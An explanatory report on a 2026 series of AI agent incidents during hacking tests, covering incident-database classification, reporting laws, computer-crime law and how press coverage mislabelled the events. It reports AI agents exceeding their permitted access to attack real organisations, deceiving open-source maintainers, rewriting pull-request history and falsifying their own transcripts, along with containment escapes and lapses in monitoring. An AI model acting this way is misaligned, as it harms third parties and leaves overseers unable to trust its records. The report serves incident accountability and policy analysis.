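Human editors at the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, filed AISI's whole test as one incident, with four news and official reports attached. The entry, *Incident 1633*, states that nobody identified any resulting real-world harm, but its standard fields list software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed. A researcher who filtered the database by harm would therefore find the case, while someone reading the description might exclude it.

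The database groups an incident under the first one reported, as a "variant", if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. Meta's incident at Irregular has its own entry, which is consistent with this rule because Meta's model is a different AI system from those in the other companies' incidents, even though the environment had the same fault. The editors also gave the 53 image postings one entry, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. So each entry covers roughly one AI system causing one kind of harm, and the number of entries can't be used to count the runs, agents or people involved.

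The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically collects and classifies events from news coverage. The monitor uses the distinction in the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), where an incident has led to actual harm and a hazard could plausibly lead to harm.

Automatic collection produces duplicates. The attack on Hugging Face has at least six entries, from the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) on 21 July to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) on 6 August. Two entries, from 30 July and 1 September, each cover Anthropic's first three incidents. The OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) wrongly combines separate events involving Meta, Anthropic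 and OpenAI, and credits the UK institute with revealing them all.

The monitor also applies its harm test loosely. It has two entries for Meta's incident, both dated 6 August and classed as incidents. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) cites harm to property and disruption of operations. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, but treats the attack itself as a realised harm. By that reasoning, almost any intrusion during a test would be an incident, even if it caused no damage.

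The monitor had at least eleven entries on these tests by 1 September. That total is close to the nine incidents in the table's second column only by coincidence, because the monitor had six entries for one event and grouped several others together. Anyone using it to measure a trend would first have to merge the duplicate entries and split the combined ones. Otherwise, a month with one heavily reported incident could look worse than a month with five that got little press coverage.

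## What the law counts and requires to be reported

Companies and testers chose their own definitions when they counted the incidents of 2026, but a developer deciding whether it must notify a regulator has to use the definition in the rules. The thresholds for reporting are mostly high. California's law, in force throughout 2026, probably didn't require developers to report most of that summer's incidents. New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is the most likely of the three to cover a break-in that injured nobody.

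### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Unauthorised access: someone gets into a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
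- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

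An incident in which nobody has been hurt is reportable only if it falls under the deception category or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

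Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The gap came from amendments that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it.

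The developer must report an incident, but an outside evaluator such as AISI or Irregular does not have to, though any member of the public may file a report. The developer has 15 days to report from when it discovers the incident, even if the evaluator knew earlier. AISI shut down its test on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. A contract requiring the evaluator to notify the developer within a day would prevent such a delay.

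Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has reported anything. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning the Act with California's law. Both states use the term "critical safety incident", and the four items New York requires in a report, as listed by the risk and insurance publisher IRMI, are the same as California's. New York's definition should therefore cover much the same incidents, but the state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the Act and could use it to settle doubtful cases differently.

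New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But New York's deadline may start running later. Under the governor's terms, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that spends three weeks deciding how to classify an event might still meet New York's deadline after missing California's. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

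Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes in comparing the three states.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) of the Act is binding, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), just after the first of the summer's disclosures.

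The Code sets a deadline for the initial report according to what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaking EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

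The period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the event. The provider must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day category is the important one for AI tests, but its scope is uncertain. The Code adopts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which lists the harms in the other three categories but doesn't mention cybersecurity. This could mean that a break-in is reportable only if it also leads to one of those harms, or that a serious breach is enough by itself. The second reading seems more natural, because the Code lists breaches alongside deaths as outcomes in their own right. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) helps only a little. It was written for high-risk AI systems, and although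 it accepts indirect causes, it still requires a resulting harm.

Deception and loss of control are not separate triggers in the Code's deadlines. They count if they lead to one of the listed outcomes.

### A voluntary federal definition

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, contains the American definition that best fits the summer's events, but it has no legal force. It gives developers ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits for the task or for human oversight. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident doesn't have to cause harm.

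This is close to the permission definition of escape, with "significant" as a threshold for severity. The word "implicit" would cover AISI's test, where the prompt didn't state how the agents could use the internet.

| Rule | Harm | Loss of control | Deception | Unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm | If it causes death or injury | Yes, against the developer, if it shows greater catastrophic risk | To model weights, if it results in death or injury |
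| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Aligned with SB 53 | Aligned with SB 53 | Aligned with SB 53 | Aligned with SB 53 |
| EU Code | Serious harm | Only through its results | Only through its results | Serious breaches, probably without further harm |
| Federal practices | Not needed | Yes, if significant | If it compromises the operator's limits | If it compromises the operator's limits |

### The evaluation exception

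SB 53's deception category applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, a developer that tested whether its model would lie to its overseers might have to report the model for doing so. No other category has the exception, so if a test led to someone's death through loss of control, the developer would have to report it whatever the test was for. The EU Code's reporting commitment has no equivalent exception.

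A capability test with open internet access probably doesn't qualify, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, and a hacking test measures something else. Any deception that a hacking test invites may not be aimed at the developer. In Irregular's scenario, for example, the model was supposed to help a malicious employee evade a fictional company's monitoring. A developer could still argue that hacking tests invite deception because the agent plays an attacker and attackers deceive people, but giving agents internet access to download tools doesn't strengthen that argument. A written scope statement would be useful evidence because it records what the test was designed to measure before anyone has a reason to describe it differently.

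An event that falls outside the exception is still not necessarily reportable. In AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 deceived open-source maintainers, but SB 53 counts only deception of the developer. Even an agent that had fooled AISI's monitoring might not have met the definition, since the monitoring was not Anthropic's. Deception during a test may therefore fall outside the law's deception category if an outside evaluator runs the test, which seems odd for a law meant to reveal this behaviour.

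The closest match among the summer's events is at OpenAI, where some agents put false entries in their own transcripts. This was deception on the developer's own systems, and it affected records used for monitoring. The test was of exploit-writing, not deception, so the exception probably would not apply. It is uncertain whether the false entries showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The ones investigators saw were small and obvious trials, which suggests they did not. But they occurred during the attack on Hugging Face, and a cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to report them.

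The federal practices need no special exception for actions the operator requested, because those actions are not "uninstructed". If testers ask a model to leave its sandbox, the escape isn't an incident, but anything significant it does afterwards without instructions could be.

### Two cases under each rule

Two invented cases show how much the rules differ. In the first, staff allow internet access for downloads, and an agent uses it to register accounts under false names on a public website. Nobody is harmed. In the second, staff leave a connection open by mistake, and an agent uses it to break into a small company's database and copy several hundred customer records. The company suffers no lasting damage.

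| Rule | False accounts, granted access | Break-in, unintended opening |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| EU Code | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable within five days |
| Federal practices, voluntary | An incident if the acts are "significant" | An incident |

The answers are most certain under California law, because neither case involves an injury or catastrophic damage, and the false names deceived a website rather than the developer.

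Under the EU Code, the first case is at most a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Providers must consider near misses when they assess risk, but the Code sets no separate deadline for reporting them. The classification could change if the agent mishandled personal data, because EU data protection rules protect a fundamental right.

The second case is more doubtful. It depends on whether a breach is enough by itself, which is disputed, and on whether copying a few hundred records is "serious". It is also unclear how the rule applies to a research model that the company never offers in Europe, although the Code's reporting commitment covers the whole life of a model. If the broad reading is right and the five-day rule applied to Anthropic's July incidents, Anthropic had until about 29 July to file an initial report, because it had found all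 three by 24 July. The Code doesn't require providers to publish these reports.

### Authorised access after *Van Buren*

Reporting rules determine whom a company must tell, but not whether anyone has committed a computer crime. In the United States, that depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access.

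In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second offence. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to enter the part of the system that held the information. Under what the Court called a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, a person either may or may not enter a system or an area within it, and a bad purpose does not make permitted entry unauthorised.

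In his search, Van Buren misused access he had been granted. If an agent uses its tester's own network for a forbidden purpose, the gate was up, so the misuse would not normally exceed authorised access under this legal test, though it is still a scope violation. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine into the host has passed a gate that was down, but the tester owns both the virtual machine and the host and has little reason to complain to prosecutors.

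The answer changes at the edge of the tester's network because a tester can authorize access only to its own systems. When GPT-5.6 Sol used a leaked token in AISI's test, AISI's connection was open to it, but the GitHub account belonged to someone who had given the model no permission. Finding a working token doesn't grant that permission. For the same reason, it makes little difference to the account's owner whether the tester opened the connection deliberately or by mistake.

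In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court reasoned that a website open to everyone has no barrier to access. An agent that reads a public page against its instructions has therefore probably not committed unauthorised access, though it has violated its scope.

Much of the law remains uncertain for cases that fall between a public page and a password-protected one. The Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as limits on access, or whether contracts and policies do too. The answer may determine whether access is unauthorized when someone opens an account under a false name, against a site's terms of service, or enters an unprotected database that its owner never meant to expose.

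A prosecutor would also need a defendant who acted intentionally. An agent isn't a legal person, and staff who left a connection open by mistake did not mean to enter anyone's system. Courts haven't settled whether to attribute an agent's apparent knowledge to its developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but nobody at Anthropic knew of the attack at the time. A tester who repeated the same set-up after a warning would be in a weaker position, though carelessness alone isn't intentional access. The victim might have a better chance with a civil claim for negligence.

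### What US authorities have done

The federal government has responded mostly through public demands and an investigation under existing law. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications through the US State Department's public website. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but the form failed to load, so it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

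The White House's Super Intelligence Force called the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent". Under the *Van Buren* test, submitting a form that anyone can submit is probably not unauthorised access, though it might break other laws. It would not be reportable under SB 53 either. The task force nevertheless told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and said this was "not optional", but it did not define "incident". Its statement also did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

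The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it discussed no new laws or rules, but gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building a reporting system for AI companies. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on the website of the software company Emergent, reports that the task force later urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, it would remove one reason for companies to stay silent, but it would not by itself create a duty to report.

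The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to answer. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reports that the investigation began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

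On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models. The demands are a way to gather evidence and are not a finding that either company broke the law.

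The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an escape, an injury or a "critical safety incident." Its request for marketing materials alongside incident records suggests that it may compare what the companies promised with what happened. SB 53 more narrowly bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company with nothing to report under SB 53 could still face an FTC case if it had advertised safeguards it didn't have.

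## Wording the public statement

The reporting rules in California, New York and the EU require information to go to regulators rather than the public. Most of what outsiders know about the summer's incidents therefore comes from statements that developers and testers wrote about themselves. Journalists and lawyers had to shorten those statements, and in doing so several of them described an open connection as an escape.

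### What a statement should contain

Readers need six facts to classify an event for themselves:

- Access: what the testers let the agent reach, and why. If they meant to give it no internet access, the statement should say so.
- Instructions: what the prompt said about targets, limits and the internet, in its exact words if possible.
- Control: which barrier the agent got past, or which one was missing, and who was responsible for it. This includes any filters or monitoring that the testers had switched off or never set up.
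- Conduct and effects: what the agent did, to whom, for how long and with what result, and whether the people affected know about it.
- Search: which runs staff have reviewed, how they reviewed them, and who noticed the problem first.
- Unknowns: what the tester has yet to establish, and when it expects to publish more.

Readers need to know what access the agent had and what controls were in place to tell whether it escaped, used an unintended opening or misused access it had. To tell whether it violated its scope, they also need to compare what it did with its instructions and the purpose of the access. A label such as "containment breach" can't replace these facts.

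A tester can supply the facts only if it kept the records. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm that compared the first three disclosures, suggests a rehearsal. Staff pick one important task an agent performs and try to establish from records alone what instructions and limits the agent had, which credentials it used, whom it contacted and which actions needed approval. They also ask which records someone could edit and which would still exist after 90 days. Editing is a concern because Claude Mythos 5 rewrote the history of its own pull request in AISI's test after a user challenged it.

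First statements will often be incomplete. Raftari recommends that publishers say in them what is uncertain and when a fuller report will follow, and keep a stable timeline and a version history so readers can see what has changed.

### Four official statements

AISI opened its report with what the agents did to real people, and only afterwards added that "this was not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment". In the next sentence, AISI says it intentionally permitted internet access, so a reader who gets that far can classify the event correctly. The word "secure" is still unfortunate, because the environment was secure for AISI's other systems but not for anybody on the internet. AISI's later statement that the agent "did not directly escape" is also unfortunate, because it could suggest that the agent escaped indirectly.

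The report's opening also makes the incident look shorter than it was, and a journalist who quoted only that part would pass on the same impression. The opening says that AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the report doesn't mention until later that the activity had begun three days before.

In August, OpenAI wrote that conditions in outside tests had "allowed for model activity to extend beyond their intended testing boundaries". This phrase covers both AISI's test and the one at Irregular, which were different kinds of event, and it would also cover an escape. In the rest of the post, OpenAI separates the two cases and describes what AISI had authorised more precisely than AISI did in its own post. But a reader wouldn't learn from the opening that a model attacked anyone. Even later, OpenAI describes the damage only indirectly. It says that Irregular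 had not found "impact beyond the affected site's own data", which implies that the model did affect the site's data.

OpenAI had been clearer in its July post about the attack on Hugging Face. It said that its models had "identified and chained vulnerabilities" across its own research environment and Hugging Face's systems. Readers can tell from this wording that the models got past a barrier.

Anthropic ended its July post by comparing its incidents with OpenAI's on four points: it had found the incidents itself, its models had gone online through an open path instead of exploiting a new flaw, the fault was mainly operational, and its newest model had stopped. All four points favour Anthropic, and it revised the claim about the fault in September. The open path is the most useful point because readers can use it to classify the event. But it describes only how Claude got online, and readers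 who remember only that point could forget that Claude then broke into three organisations, which the post says in its first paragraph.

Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the clash between its fictional company's name and a real domain. In AI safety, that phrase normally means people supervising an AI system. Irregular meant a mistake, so it could suggest almost the opposite of what happened. The explanation also draws attention away from the open connection. The post says that internet access "was unintentionally made available" but doesn't explain how or by whom.

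The table compares how much of the necessary information each statement gave.

| Fact | AISI | OpenAI, on its case at Irregular | Anthropic, July | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internet, for downloading tools | None intended | None intended | None intended |
| Instructions | No rule on internet use, and some faulty prompts | Prompt said there was no internet | Prompt said there was no internet and set no limits on the search | Target's name and internal addresses, but no mention of the false claim about the internet |
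| Control | Network open by choice, no live monitoring | A misconfiguration, unexplained | A misconfiguration after a misunderstanding with Irregular | Internet access controls, unexplained |
| Conduct and effects | Main behaviours, with a count of actions | One website, with no count of runs | Each of three incidents | One scenario, with no count of victims |
| Search | All 122 runs | Irregular's audit under way, no figures | 141,006 runs | "All relevant logs", no figures |
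| Unknowns | What the agents believed, and how likely the behaviour is elsewhere | Whether the audit will find more | Whether newer models really behave better | Whether the audit will find more |

AISI and Anthropic gave readers far more detail than Irregular did. Irregular's only figure was that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and it didn't say how many incidents or simulations there were. If it had run 200,000 simulations, for example, there could have been up to 19 incidents.

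### How an open connection became an escape

Anthropic's July post says that Claude did not "deliberately attempt to escape its test environment". But within a day, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Anthropic had said its models "broke out". The article explains the misconfiguration a few paragraphs later. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that "the models managed to escape, the company said in a post". ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* describes Claude as escaping containment three times. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described OpenAI's case and then wrote that Claude models had "similarly escaped".

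The word "similarly" suggests how the mistake spread. OpenAI's models really had escaped, and Anthropic's announcement came nine days later, so it was easy to report the second story as a repeat of the first.

These reports are partly defensible, because in ordinary English a dog that wanders out through a gate somebody forgot to close has escaped, and by that standard Claude escaped too. But a reader couldn't tell from them whether Anthropic needed a stronger barrier or only had to check its settings. The ordinary use of the word also doesn't excuse attributing the claim to Anthropic.

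Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* with an editor's note saying that a misunderstanding left the environment connected to the internet and that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" it.

More often, an article's text was right and its headings were wrong. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* says that someone had unintentionally left the path open, but describes the incidents under the heading "Three breakouts". CyberScoop's headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, calls the incidents escapes, although the article says Irregular provided the internet access unintentionally. The headline also repeats the confusing phrase "human oversight". The article attributes the attacks on the matching domain to Mythos, although Anthropic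 had named Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular's post named no models, which may have contributed to the error.

Leaving out the cause can mislead as much as using the wrong label. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) never mentions that the connection was open by mistake, and it describes OpenAI's models as having gone rogue. A reader could reasonably conclude that Claude had broken out in the same way.

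AISI's test was relabelled less often, but the new label changed the meaning more, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, said in a notice about an event on 24 August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had all "announced serious AI agent containment failures". AISI had announced a serious incident but denied that any model escaped. Most readers would wrongly take "containment failure" to mean that a barrier failed. The term is still defensible as a broad description, because AISI wrote that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

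Other writers used the same disclosures but distinguished between the cases. Lowenstein Sandler lists a containment failure for OpenAI, a configuration error for Anthropic and "No containment failure" for AISI. It warns that treating them as one kind of event will lead to the wrong repairs. For example, a tester who thought AISI's agents had escaped might buy a stronger virtual machine, which would not have protected the people those agents contacted. Virtualization Review (2026) explained that Claude had used an open path that neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about. ComplexDiscovery wrote that Kimi K3's case "was not an escape".

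Willison (2026) filed the summer's posts under his own tag, "accidental-cyberattacks". The tag usefully describes what happened to outsiders without implying that anything broke. However, because Mythos 5 did not invent a second reviewer by accident, "accidental" fits the testers better than the agents.

### When an AI system writes the summary

Many people will learn about these incidents from an AI-generated answer rather than an article. Raftari checked one such answer about the attack on Hugging Face against OpenAI's reports. The answer got the outline right, including the package mirror, the messages between agents and the reduced safeguards. But the phrase "escaped virtual containment" merged several separate failures into one. The answer also said the agents "acted independently", which hid how much they had relied on shared infrastructure and on what earlier runs had left there. Raftari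 adds that readers should not accept the answer's exact totals, or its claims about government reactions and complete remediation, without a source for each.

Raftari calls the underlying problem "source laundering". An AI system puts a publisher's name beside a paragraph without showing which sentence the publisher supports, and the reader assumes that it supports them all. To avoid this, he sorts claims into three levels:

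- Level A: first-hand evidence from the parties to an incident, technical reports, regulators and standards bodies.
- Level B: reputable reporting that says where each claim comes from.
- Level C: anything found only in an AI-generated answer, as well as unverified inference.

Claims at the lowest level can suggest questions but can't establish facts.

A single answer doesn't show how often AI summaries go wrong or whether they do worse than journalists. This one was arguably less misleading than some of the press coverage, because OpenAI's agents did escape, whereas CRN and Fortune said Anthropic had announced an escape when its post denied one. Raftari's remedy of tracing a claim to its source works for both AI summaries and press coverage, since the post CRN cites doesn't support CRN's sentence.

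That check is impossible if nobody has published a first-hand account. Google reportedly did not at first publicly disclose that its Gemini model had entered three organisations in May, because it judged that they had suffered no damage. Raftari found no technical report from Google. Google's silence left others to choose what to call the case. Raftari's reference list includes a Reuters headline calling it the "first known breakout" by Google's AI, although the reports he relies on describe an unintended internet connection.

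### Does "escape" serve publicity?

Some critics suspect that companies benefit from dramatic accounts of their own models. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators asked whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new tools. Constellation Research asks in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the news was a "real worry or marketing". The companies had a plausible motive, since a model that can break out of a secure facility sounds very capable, and Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock market listings expected to value each at more than $1 trillion.

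Nolan also thinks that fears about autonomous agents could put the listings at risk, which would give the companies a motive to play incidents down. Nothing in the published investigations suggests that anyone staged an incident, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic's description of its models' techniques does little to promote them, since it stresses weak passwords and the absence of any complex vulnerability. Most importantly, journalists and lawyers, not Anthropic, said that Claude had escaped.

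The critics are right that "escape" exaggerates what Claude did, because getting online took no skill. "Rogue" has a similar problem. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the word risks hiding the human decisions behind an incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Raftari similarly objects that the word leaves out the causes that engineers could fix.

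Official statements contain some subtle self-promotion. AISI called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and said it had found the behaviour through its own procedures, although a stranger had already publicly warned about the malicious code. Anthropic emphasised that its newest model had stopped, though its later tests made that look like luck.

### Does "misconfiguration" play down the harm?

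The opposite complaint, that technical terms make an attack sound like an administrative error, has better evidence, mostly from Irregular's post. The Record points out that Irregular wrote of "a handful" of cases and never gave a total. Irregular also said it had no evidence of a breach of any "customer's systems". Its customers are AI companies, so the statement doesn't cover the businesses that their models attacked. Alan Woodward, the computer scientist who criticised the post, thinks the sentence is probably true as intended but could mislead because of where it appears.

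Some of the criticism goes too far. Woodward saw a contradiction between Irregular's claim that its customers' cases shared one underlying issue and its remark that internet access was related to many different incidents. Both could be true, because the second statement refers to several organisations' incidents, which could include AISI's and OpenAI's own. The Record also writes that the post doesn't say whether affected third parties had been told, but the current version says twice that they were.

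Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Because this happened with several developers' models, he suspects the problem is hard to fix and not specific to one company's training. If the public statement mentioned only the misconfiguration, readers would miss this pattern.

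"Misconfiguration" and "not an escape" are still accurate descriptions of these cases, and they help other testers know what to check. They play down an incident only when they replace an account of what the agent did. AISI's denial of an escape is fair because it follows a description of fake identities and malicious code. Irregular admits in its post that models exploited vulnerabilities and entered a production database, but only well after opening with assurances that the incidents were not separate and that the issue was resolved.

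Arguing over the label can also distract from a failure that neither label covers. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, separates the incidents by cause much as Lowenstein Sandler does, but says their common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm in June and staff let the run continue. Still, every statement should include whether anyone was monitoring the agents and what they did in response.

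### Two rewrites

The following examples are invented. Suppose a government institute gives an agent internet access so that it can download tools, and the agent sends malicious files to several programmers, who refuse to open them. A newspaper prints this headline:

> Rogue AI escapes government lab and attacks programmers

A more accurate version is only a little longer:

> AI given internet access for hacking test tried to trick real programmers

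The new headline tells readers that the testers opened the connection and that the attempt failed. It is still alarming, as it should be.

In the second example, a company's agent breaks into a small shop's website during a test that should have been offline. The company publishes this statement:

> A configuration issue during routine testing led to limited model activity outside intended parameters. We have no evidence of any impact on our customers, and no sandbox escape occurred. We have resolved the issue.

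With the six facts included, it might read:

> Between 3 and 5 March, an AI agent that we were testing broke into a small shop's website and copied 340 customer records. We had told the agent that it had no internet access, but we had not told it which systems it could attack. Our testing partner had left the connection open by mistake, and neither of us had checked it, so the agent did not have to get past any barrier to go online. We had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and nobody was watching the test live. We learned of the break-in on 9 March, when the shop's owner traced it to us. We have since read the logs of all 2,100 runs of this test and found no other attack on an outside system. We have not finished reviewing our other tests, and we do not know whether the agent realised that the shop was real. We will publish our findings by 30 April.

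Every sentence in the first version could be true. The shop was not a customer, the agent did not escape, and the partner has since closed the connection. The second version moves the point about the barrier to after the break-in, where it explains how the agent got online.
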